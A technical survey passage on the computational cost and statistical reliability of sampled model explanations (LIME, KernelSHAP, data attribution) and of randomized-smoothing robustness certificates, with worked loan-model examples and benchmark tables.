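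Researchers disagree about how much sampling noise affects LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to it because distant variations get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty "that should not be overlooked". Giving distant variations little weight can also make the noise worse, since a narrow σ leaves fewer variations with much influence on the fit.

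Using a fixed random seed makes explanations repeatable, but it hides the error without reducing it. Running the method several times and reporting the spread is more informative. Users can then reduce the spread with more evaluations or a better estimator, or report two features as tied. *The Explanation Game* (2019) attaches confidence intervals to Shapley estimates, but notes that using them with the least-squares method relies on the unproven assumption that the method is unbiased. The ten-part version of the regression-adjusted estimators does not need this assumption.

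Another remedy is to combine several explanations. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) converts the outputs of LIME and SHAP into if-then rules and merges them with rules from Anchors into one rule per input. It chooses among the rules by how many cases each covers, how reliably it predicts the model's output and how short it is. The user no longer has to reconcile conflicting explanations, but the merged rule can still be wrong if the methods share an error.

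None of these remedies guarantees that similar inputs will receive similar explanations. Koriche and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which found that inputs a person would consider the same can get very different linear explanations. More samples would remove only the part of the difference that comes from sampling. If the model behaves differently around the two inputs, exact explanations would differ too.

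## How sampled explanations scale with the size of the dataset

The number of rows in a dataset affects how much computation explanations need in three ways. First, each row a user wants explained needs its own explanation. Second, each row in the background set adds model evaluations to every explanation, so a bank that explains all its rows, using all of them as the background set, does four times as much work when its dataset doubles. Third, to find out which training rows led to a prediction, a user has to estimate how the model would behave without them, which may mean retraining it.

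### Background rows

For each set of features it samples, KernelSHAP runs the model once per background row. Lee and colleagues used it on a dataset of Amazon employees' requests for access to company resources. They sampled 128 sets of features and used all 26,215 training rows as the background set, so each explanation took

128 × 26,215 = 3,355,520 model evaluations

With a tree model, each explanation took 60 seconds. Explaining all 6,554 rows of the test set would have taken 4.6 days, but Lee and colleagues explained at most 200 rows per dataset.

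Most users choose a much smaller background set. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of stray signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, used 250 random rows and cites the SHAP software's advice that 100 to 1,000 are usually adequate. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues note in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) that the error from using random rows shrinks only with the square root of their number. The error from sampling feature sets shrinks at the same rate, so reducing both errors tenfold can take 100 times as many feature sets and 100 times as many background rows, or 10,000 times as many evaluations.

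Whether a few hundred background rows are enough depends on how people use the explanations. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, compared background sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows and found that the average importance of each feature over the test set hardly changed. But individual explanations can vary even when the average over many rows is steady.

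Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each prediction five times, with a different background set of 100 rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. The budget of 1,024 feature combinations covers every combination of the dataset's ten features, so the choice of background rows probably caused most of the disagreement. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature came first in about 96% of runs. The numerical differences between runs were small on all the datasets, but enough to reorder features with similar effects.

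A larger background set would help, but one such run, explaining 9,000 rows of the credit data, already took about 24 hours on a GPU. Using all 36,000 training rows as the background set would multiply the number of evaluations by 360.

### Compressing the background set

Baniecki and colleagues' method, "compress then explain", chooses a small background set that represents the full data better than a random sample does. It uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the rows into two closely matched halves and keeps one. The aim is for averages over the remaining rows to match averages over the full data, for a broad class of smooth functions. The largest mismatch over that class is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For the average output v(S) in the Shapley formula, with smoothed versions of both sets of rows,

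|v_small(S) − v_full(S)| ≤ C × MMD

where C is the largest absolute value the model can output. Reducing the MMD therefore limits the error for every set of features at once.

Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. On a laptop-class processor, KernelSHAP then explained about 9,000 rows in 30 minutes, roughly a sixtieth of the time it took with the full background set. A random sample of 128 rows would have been just as fast, so the benefit of compression is its greater accuracy. Across five datasets and several explanation methods, Baniecki and colleagues measured errors 20% to 45% lower than with random samples of the same size. On credit data, KernelSHAP's error fell by 39%. By the square-root rule, a random sample would need about 2.7 times as many rows to match that, which fits their estimate that compression saves a factor of two to three in evaluations. (For the largest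 datasets, their reference explanations used only 20 times as many rows as the compressed set, not the full data.)

Rankings improved less. When Hwang and colleagues used compressed background sets on their credit data, the top feature still differed in 32% of pairs of runs, down from 43%. They also tried k-means clustering, which replaces the rows with a few cluster centers. Repeated runs agreed closely, but the explanations were three to eight times further from the full-background answer than explanations from random samples were. A user who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would not notice this error.

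Users of tree models can avoid the problem with Woodelf, Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm.

### Reusing evaluations when columns depend on each other

RelShap, Lee and colleagues' method, needs fewer model evaluations when one column determines another. In their loan example, fixing an applicant's age also fixes the life stage, because RelShap allows only possible combinations. The sets {age} and {age, life stage} therefore produce the same rows and the same average output. With four features, this reduces the 16 possible sets to 12 distinct ones. RelShap adds the implied features to each set it samples and runs the model only if it has not already evaluated the resulting set.

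The saving depends on how often the sampler draws equivalent sets. If q(C) is the probability that one draw falls in a group C of equivalent sets, then M independent draws require on average

Σ [ 1 − (1 − q(C))^M ]

distinct evaluations, where the sum is over all groups. A group with a probability of 5% comes up about five times in 100 draws, and RelShap has to evaluate it only once. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large sets, so it benefits most when single columns determine others.

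The table gives the time per explanation for KernelSHAP on a tree model. Removing impossible combinations changes the Shapley values, but reusing evaluations does not, so the difference between the last two columns is the time saved without changing the values.

| Dataset | Dependencies on a single column | Standard | Impossible combinations removed | Evaluations also reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
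| Churn (phone customers) | 25 | 24.4 s | 20.0 s | 12.1 s |
| SpeedDating | 55 | 46.0 s | 45.4 s | 37.2 s |
| Amazon access requests | 4 | 60.4 s | 51.6 s | 56.6 s |
| German Credit | 0 | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |

On TPC-H, a business database with 106 such dependencies, the time fell from 6.5 seconds with standard KernelSHAP to 1.8 with both changes. German Credit has no single-column dependencies, and the extra checking doubled the time. Finding the dependencies takes under 12 seconds on most of the datasets and about eight minutes on SpeedDating, which has 121 features. Even there, the faster explanations save as much time as the search took after about 55 rows.

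On the Churn dataset, RelShap's speed advantage over standard KernelSHAP grew with the number of background rows, because KernelSHAP's running time rose faster than the number of rows while RelShap's stayed roughly flat. This makes RelShap most useful for large tables built from databases, where one column often determines others.

### Rows to explain

The number of rows to explain also limits what researchers can test. Liang and colleagues compared explanation methods on 12 datasets and cut every dataset with more than 2,000 rows to 2,000, citing LIME's "prohibitive runtime".

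On a dataset with 81 features and a forest of 100 trees, LIME took only 0.24 seconds per row on 16 processor cores, compared with 0.009 seconds for TreeSHAP. But Liang and colleagues needed an explanation for every training row and averaged their results over 20 runs. If each run computes new explanations, LIME takes about 2.6 hours for 2,000 rows and would take 2.7 days for 50,000. TreeSHAP would explain the 50,000 rows in about 2.6 hours.

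More training data can also slow each explanation, because trees with more rows to separate can grow deeper. When Liang and colleagues let the trees split down to single rows instead of stopping at five, TreeSHAP's time on one dataset rose from 0.007 to 0.063 seconds per row, and LIME's rose from 0.11 to 0.13.

A sample of 2,000 rows is reasonable for comparing methods or estimating average importance, but subsampling does not help a bank that must give every refused applicant an explanation. Liang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the full datasets, leaving out LIME.

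### Training rows

Some explanations trace a prediction to training rows instead of features. A bank might ask, for example, which past loans led its model to refuse an applicant. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced one way to answer this in 2022, called a datamodel. It is a linear model, fitted separately for each test input x, that predicts the output for x from the set S of rows used in training:

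output for x after training on S ≈ b + Σ w(i), summed over the rows i in S

The weight w(i) estimates how much training row i raises or lowers the output. The procedure resembles LIME's but uses random subsets of the training data instead of random variations on the input, so each sample requires a whole training run rather than one model evaluation. Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They could use the same networks for every test image, since each additional datamodel needs only the networks' outputs on that image and another regression. A larger training set still requires more computation, because there are more weights to estimate and each run takes longer.

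Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, replace retraining with gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a row's loss changes as the model's parameters change. Removing training row z changes the loss on x by approximately

(1/N) × g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where N is the number of training rows, g(x) and g(z) are the gradients for the two rows, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. H has one row and one column per parameter, so for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries and has to be approximated.

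TRAK, a method from 2023, avoids this large matrix by treating the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are its gradients. It compresses each gradient with a random projection, applies a standard formula for the effect of one row on a linear model, and averages the results over several trained networks. It computes about one gradient per training row for each network, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

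Gradient methods are less reliable for groups of rows than for single rows. Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and two of the numbers are 14. Removing one 14 lowers the average by 1, and the formula for influence functions predicts 0.9. Removing both lowers it by 2.25, but the two predictions add up to only 1.8, so the relative error doubles from 10% to 20%. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same kind of underestimate in real models.

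Lu and colleagues estimate a Shapley value for each person or organization that supplied training images to an image generator. The value measures the contributor's effect on an overall property of the generated images, such as quality or diversity, rather than on a single output. Retraining on subsets is computationally demanding here too, but grouping the images by contributor helps. One of their datasets, for example, has 5,000 paintings but only 258 artists.

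SurrogateSHAP avoids retraining by using the full model throughout. To estimate what a model trained on only some artists would produce, it generates images in those artists' styles with the full model and measures their quality. It then fits decision trees to the results for several hundred subsets and computes the trees' exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP. Each total below is Lu and colleagues' average time per subset multiplied by the number of subsets they sampled. "Training" means full retraining for the small photographs and fine-tuning for the other two datasets.

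| Dataset | Contributors | Subsets | Total time with training | Total time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-20) | 20 | 600 | 98 days | 4.5 days |
| Post-Impressionist paintings | 258 | 700 | 63 days | 5.3 days |
| Fashion products | 100 | 800 | 58 days | 20 days |

The shortcut assumes that the images for one artist would look much the same if the model had never seen the excluded artists. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on how much the images would change, but measuring that change requires training on subsets, which they did for 100 subsets per dataset. On the photographs, the shortcut's typical error was 7% of the range of values, compared with 5% between two training runs that differed only in their random seed. On the fashion products, the corresponding figures were 27% and 12%.

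Another test measured how well each method could predict the results of training on new subsets containing half the contributors. The scores are rank correlations, where 100 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. Leave-one-out retrains the model without each contributor in turn.

| Property of the images | TRAK | Leave-one-out | SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: Inception score (quality and variety) | 24 | 48 | 80 |
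| Photographs: similarity to real images | 13 | 35 | 51 |
| Paintings: aesthetic score | −5 | 0 | 39 |
| Fashion: diversity | 6 | −4 | 32 |

TRAK did poorly, but it was built to trace individual outputs to individual training rows through the training loss. Lu and colleagues added up its scores for each contributor and compared the totals with properties that the loss does not measure. The results are good evidence against using TRAK this way, but little evidence about how well it explains one classifier's decision. SurrogateSHAP's own scores on the paintings and fashion products are also too low to determine how much each contributor should be paid.

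A rough ranking can be enough to find a fault. Lu and colleagues trained an image generator on skin photographs from ten hospitals and found that melanoma and the patient's sex had a correlation of 0.21 in its images. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of the correlation to one hospital, whose photographs often showed body hair. When the researchers retrained the generator without that hospital's data, the correlation fell almost to zero.

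## The case for sampled certificates: randomized smoothing

Researchers who use sampling to certify predictions make much the same argument as those who use it to explain them. Among exact methods, verifiers struggle with larger networks, and Lipschitz-bounded networks lose a lot of accuracy on images. Randomized smoothing only requires querying a classifier, whatever its size or architecture, and its certificates have a stated probability of error, usually 0.1%. Its supporters would rather have such a certificate for the model they want to use than a proof for a smaller one.

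Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no certified defense except randomized smoothing had worked on full-resolution ImageNet images. That is no longer true, because Hu and colleagues now issue exact certificates for networks with one to two billion parameters. Smoothing still certifies many more images at larger radii.

### Adding noise and counting votes

Smoothing turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise to every feature, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The class that f returns most often is g's prediction:

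g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[ f(x + ε) = c ], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each feature, and the user chooses it. If the top class has a probability p above 1/2, g's prediction is the same for every input closer to x than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2.33 for 99%.

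The loan model provides a simple check of the certified radius. Near the refused applicant, the score has weights of 1, 2 and −2 and is 25 short of approval. If the score is linear everywhere, adding independent noise with σ = 5 (thousand dollars) to each of the three figures gives it a standard deviation of 3 × 5 = 15, where 3 is the length of the weight vector. Approval requires the noise to raise the score by 25, or 1.67 standard deviations, so the model refuses 95.2% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 5 × 1.67 = 8.33, which matches the distance of 25/3 to the decision boundary.

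Cohen and colleagues prove that the two radii agree for every two-class linear classifier, in which case g and f are also the same classifier. For other models, g and f can give different answers, and the certificate covers only g. A bank that wants the guarantee therefore has to base its decisions on the votes, not on a single run of its original model.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose an adversary moves the input by δ, so that the noisy copies center on x + δ. All we know about f is that it returned the top class for a share p of the copies around x. In the proof, we look for the classifier that also does this but returns the top class for the smallest share of the copies around x + δ.

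Such a classifier would return the top class at points that are likely when the noise centers on x but unlikely when it centers on x + δ. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, it gives the top class a probability of

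Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above 1/2 as long as the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if p is 84% and σ is 0.5, a move of 0.25 can lower the top class's probability to 69%, and a move of 0.5 can lower it to 50%.

No one can certify a larger radius from p alone, because f might be the classifier with the flat boundary. Other researchers later derived the same radius from a Lipschitz bound, by proving that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 for every distance σ the input moves. Smoothing gives any model the kind of limited sensitivity that designers of Lipschitz networks have to build into every layer.

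### How many samples a radius takes

Cohen and colleagues estimate p because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. They run the model on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the model predicts that class. They use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α = 0.001. This bound replaces p in the radius formula, and the procedure abstains if the bound is 1/2 or less. If the loan model refused 952 of 1,000 noisy copies, the lower bound would be about 92.7%, and the certified radius would be 7.3 instead of 8.3.

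Even if all n copies receive the top class, p may be less than 1. The probability of a unanimous vote is pⁿ, so the lowest plausible p is α^(1/n), and the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this limit for α = 0.001, and the radius when 99% of the copies receive the top class.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p, unanimous vote | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 99% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
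| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

If the top class receives 99% of the votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 2.33σ, so samples beyond the first 10,000 add very little. If the votes are unanimous, the radius keeps growing with more samples, but slowly. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

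A smaller probability of error is much easier to get than a larger radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius by less than 5%, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A bank that issues a million certificates would then expect at most one false certificate instead of up to 1,000. This is a good answer to the objection that smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic.

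The number of evaluations is a more serious objection. In 2019, certifying one image on a single GPU took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, and Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 would have taken over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Faster hardware has not removed the problem, because people now use larger models. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying a vision transformer's predictions with 100,000 samples each took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on a data-center GPU.

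Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An adversary can exploit this by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate still holds for g, but a program that estimates g from a few votes may abstain.

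### The cost in accuracy

The theorem applies to any model, but a model that can't recognize noisy inputs gets few useful certificates. When Lin and colleagues smoothed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, only 8.4% of images received a correct prediction with a vote clearly above one half. Training on noisy images raised this share to 63.4%, and on ImageNet it raised the share from 0.4% to 56.5%.

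More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers correctly classified 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, 37% of images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1. That radius covers a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

Users who don't want to retrain a classifier can put a denoiser in front of it. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model as the denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier. At σ = 0.5, the pair classified 74.4% of images correctly and certified 52.4% at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network trained for that radius certified 22.4%.

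A difference of 30 points is strong evidence for sampling when the model has to handle varied photographs. But the smoothed classifier needs 10,000 runs of both networks for each certificate, while the Lipschitz network needs one run.

### The limit set by dimension

All these radii are straight-line distances, but verification researchers more often consider changes of up to ε in every pixel value independently. If all d values in an image change by ε, the image moves a straight-line distance of ε√d. A certified radius of R therefore covers a change of only R/√d per value.

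Suppose a certificate must cover changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every value of an image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the certified radius must be 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values and needs a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2 for ImageNet, more than three times the full range from black to white. Hardly any classifier could recognize an image under that much noise.

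Three groups of researchers, led by Greg Yang, Aounon Kumar and Avrim Blum, showed in 2020 that using another kind of noise doesn't solve this problem. Kumar's group proved that, for a broad class of distributions that draw each pixel's noise independently, the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Among generalized Gaussian distributions, ordinary Gaussian noise is optimal up to a constant factor.

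Blum's group proved that if a noise distribution protects all base classifiers, the standard deviation of its noise on nearly every pixel has to grow in proportion to ε√d. This holds even when the noise on different pixels is related. Yang's group proved a similar limit for any certificate based only on how often each class wins under random noise.

These results don't apply to certificates that use more information about the model, such as a verifier's bounds or a Lipschitz constant. They also don't rule out certificates for straight-line distance or for the sum of the changes to all pixels, where Laplace and uniform noise work well. A model with 20 tabular features loses little, because √20 is about 4.5.

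Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can also tolerate more noise. A 224-by-224 image has 16 pixels for each one in a 56-by-56 version, and averaging 16 noisy pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. The classifier could then tolerate four times the noise level, which would cancel the fourfold increase in √d.

This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat information, and results so far suggest it doesn't help enough. Even on small CIFAR images, Sun and colleagues certify at best 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover a change of 8 levels in every pixel. Smoothing is therefore a poor substitute for a verifier when the threat is a small change to every pixel.

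### Fewer samples for each input

Drawing fewer samples for every input saves time but treats clear and doubtful cases alike. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, set a separate sample budget for each input. They first compute, for every possible p, the smallest number of samples that keeps the expected radius within a chosen distance of the radius the full budget would certify. For each new input, they estimate a rough range for p from a small pilot sample, look up the budgets for both ends of the range, and use the larger one.

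Giving the most samples to inputs with p close to 1 often works best, because Φ⁻¹ is steep there and a slightly tighter bound on p adds a lot to the radius. In one example, giving 35,000 samples to an input with p = 0.51 and 65,000 to one with p = 0.99 certifies a larger average radius than giving each 50,000, with the same total number of evaluations.

On an ImageNet classifier, Chen and colleagues cut the total time from 962 to 250 minutes while allowing a loss of at most 0.05 in radius. Lin and colleagues measured a much smaller saving with the same method, from 123.5 to 109.9 seconds per ImageNet image. The saving depends on how many inputs have a p that needs a large budget, so it can vary a lot between models.

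The statistics are also flawed. The usual confidence bound requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the votes, but Chen and colleagues use the pilot votes to choose the size and then count them again in the final bound, so the stated 0.1% does not strictly hold. Drawing a fresh sample after the pilot would fix this and add only as many evaluations as the pilot took.

Early stopping goes further by checking the votes as they come in. Repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a lucky streak. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once.

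One way to build such a bound is to bet against the claim that p is too low. Suppose the user wants a radius of σ, which requires p to be above 84.1%. The user starts with one dollar and a guess that p is 99%. Each vote for the top class multiplies the money by 0.99/0.841, or 1.18, and any other vote multiplies it by 0.01/0.159, or 0.063. If p were 84.1% or less, the money would not grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching $1,000 would be at most one in 1,000. The user can therefore stop and issue the certificate as soon as the money reaches $1,000.

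If p is 99%, this takes a little over 50 votes on average. If p is 90% and the user guesses 90%, the factors are closer to 1, so it takes roughly 480 votes. Guessing 99% when p is 90% would usually lose the money and leave the input without a certificate. But a bad guess can't raise the risk of a false certificate, as long as the user makes it before seeing the votes.

In *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) train a small model to make a suitable guess for each image. They report needing 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods, with similar certification performance. Because the guarantee holds whenever sampling stops, an operator can keep sampling where a mistake would be dangerous and stop early elsewhere. The small model's errors should affect only the number of samples, provided it guesses without access to the votes it is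 betting on.

Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that early stopping barely changes the share of images certified. The betting method from 2024 reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 40.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 41.4% for the fixed sample, and 45.6% of the ImageNet images, compared with 45.4%. At 1.2 seconds per image, one GPU would process a million CIFAR-sized images in about two weeks, instead of almost four months.

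Some methods, including those from Park and colleagues and from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), replace the sampling with a trained network or a single noisy run, but their guarantees hold only on average over many inputs.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, is designed to avoid nearly all the noisy runs. It runs the network once on the original input and calculates how fast the features in the last hidden layer change with the input. It treats this change as linear across the whole range of the noise, so that Gaussian noise on the input becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores. The Laplace bridge, a further approximation, converts the distribution of the scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities.

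Sampling from the Dirichlet distribution is fast because each sample has only one number per class. The method draws 100,000 samples, counts how often the top class has the highest probability, computes a lower confidence bound on that share, and uses the bound in the usual radius formula. The time per image fell to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for a compact network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

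The radius theorem needs a lower bound on the real p, but Lin and colleagues' confidence bound is for the Dirichlet distribution, not the votes of the real network. It therefore doesn't support their claim that the method preserves smoothing's formal guarantees. Their theorem shows that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the scores vary little, but it includes a constant that they do not calculate and doesn't bound the error from treating the features as linear.

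Their results show these errors can be very large. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the correct class won a clear majority of the noisy votes on 8.4% of images under ordinary sampling. Laplace-bridged smoothing certified a correct majority on 85.4%. The 8.4% comes from running the network on the noisy images, so about 77% of the images must have received certificates that are false for that smoothed classifier. On ImageNet the two figures were 0.4% and 67.0%.

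A fast estimate of robustness could still help in choosing which inputs to examine more closely. But the method gives neither an exact nor a probabilistic guarantee for each input, so its speed is not comparable with that of early stopping.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

Dual smoothing, which Sun and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, takes longer to run but gives better radii. A single noise level can't work well for both small and large radii, because low noise can't certify a large radius and high noise makes the classifier less accurate. The best level also varies greatly between images.

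Choosing the best σ for each input would break the proof, because the adversary's altered image might receive a different σ, and the votes at one noise level don't bound the votes at another. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They also formalized the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

To keep σ constant, they train a second network to choose it from a short list and smooth that network too. The second network's certified radius is the distance within which its choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of this distance and the classifier's own radius. Each of the two certificates gets half the permitted error probability α, so the total remains 0.1%. With 10,000 unanimous votes, halving α reduces the largest radius only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

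The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that were correctly classified and certified at each radius, with 10,000 samples. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies the noise level. Only the last two rows use networks with additional training on noisy images.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all inputs | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
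| 0.5 for all inputs | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 for all inputs | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The zeros follow from the sample size. With 10,000 samples and a noise level of 0.25, randomized smoothing can't certify a radius above 3.20 × 0.25 = 0.80, however good the classifier is.

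Dual smoothing beat Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0, but a fixed noise level of 0.5 beat dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.25. A user who knows which radius matters is therefore better off with a single noise level chosen for it. Dual smoothing is more useful when the required radius varies or is unknown, because it performs fairly well across the range. It took 22.6 seconds per image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

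On ImageNet, dual smoothing certified 48.0% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 41.0% for Multiscale. At a radius of 2, it certified 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for a fixed noise level of 1.0.

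## The case for reusing explanations across inputs

Early stopping reduces the number of samples each input needs, but each new explanation still starts from scratch. Some researchers regard this as wasteful, because similar inputs often share an explanation. In the loan model, a local surrogate fitted to the refused applicant has weights of +1 for income, +2 for savings and −2 for debt. A surrogate fitted to an applicant with an income of 43, savings of 4 and debt of 22 has the same weights, as does one fitted to anyone else whose debt is well above their savings. A bank that runs LIME on each of these applicants uses thousands of model evaluations to recompute the same three weights.

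The bank could instead work out the region in which one explanation stays accurate and give that explanation to every applicant within it. Or it could train an amortised explainer, which learns from many inputs how to explain new ones.

### Finding the region where an explanation holds

Ecertify, Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, searches for the largest cube around an input in which the input's explanation maintains a required level of fidelity. Fidelity at a point is 1 minus the gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's. In a cube of half-width w, each feature can change by up to w in either direction. Ecertify needs only query access to the model.

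Suppose the bank tolerates explanations that miss the score by up to 10 points. The surrogate is exact as long as debt exceeds savings. If the refused applicant's savings rise by a and debt falls by b, the two cross once a + b passes 15, and the surrogate's error is then 2 × (a + b − 15). The error exceeds 10 when a + b is more than 20, so the largest valid cube has a half-width of 10. (Negative savings would be an overdraft.)

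Ecertify finds this cube by doubling the half-width until a test fails, then halving the remaining range. Starting at 4, half-widths of 4 and 8 might pass. At 16, it might then find a point with savings up by 14 and debt down by 12, where the error is 22. It ignores any feature that changed by 8 or less, since that cube has already passed, and uses the smallest remaining change, 12, as an upper limit. Next it tries 10, halfway between 8 and 12, and if that passes, 11. After testing a fixed number of cubes, ten in the experiments, it reports the largest that passed. Each new test queries only points outside the cube that has already passed.

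There are three strategies for choosing these points. Uniform sampling spreads all the queries at random. The incremental strategy divides the queries into rounds, each of which picks random centers and samples a cloud of points around each center. It starts with two centers and doubles the number each round, so the clouds become more numerous and sparser. The adaptive strategy also samples clouds, but repeatedly drops the half of the centers whose clouds had the better fidelities. With 1,000 queries, a round can start with 16 centers and one query each, and finish with two centers and 12 queries each.

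### The chance of missing the worst point

Let F be the chance that one uniform query lands on a point whose fidelity is close to the worst in the cube, within a chosen margin. All Q queries miss such points with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). The search therefore finds one with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q F)

In the loan example, a cube of half-width 11 is slightly too large. Violations take up 1.7% of the space between it and the approved cube of half-width 10. A hundred queries have at least an 81% chance of finding a violation, and a thousand will almost certainly find one.

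F can be far smaller when there are many features. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested Ecertify on a function that, near the center, adds up all d features, with an explanation that gives each feature three quarters of its true weight. They allowed an error of 0.25, which occurs when the features add up to 1 or −1. The correct half-width is therefore 1/d, because the features then reach that total only when all of them are at their limit in the same direction. In a cube twice as wide, random positive and negative values mostly cancel out. With 10 features, only about 0.5% of uniform queries would exceed the allowed error and so show that the cube is too large. With 100 features, fewer than one in 10^18 would.

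The measured half-widths were nevertheless close to the correct ones, with up to 10,000 queries per cube:

| Features | Correct half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 |

At 10,000 features, uniform sampling took 5 seconds, the adaptive strategy took 88 seconds, and the incremental strategy took 113 seconds. A general-purpose optimizer that Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted for comparison took 73 minutes.

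The rule for shrinking the cube may explain much of this accuracy. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, the smallest movement along any coordinate of a random violating point averages about 1/(d + 1). That is almost exactly the correct answer for this function, so the first ceiling would be close to it by coincidence. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or largest movement as the ceiling instead, Ecertify overestimated the cube's size in high dimensions.

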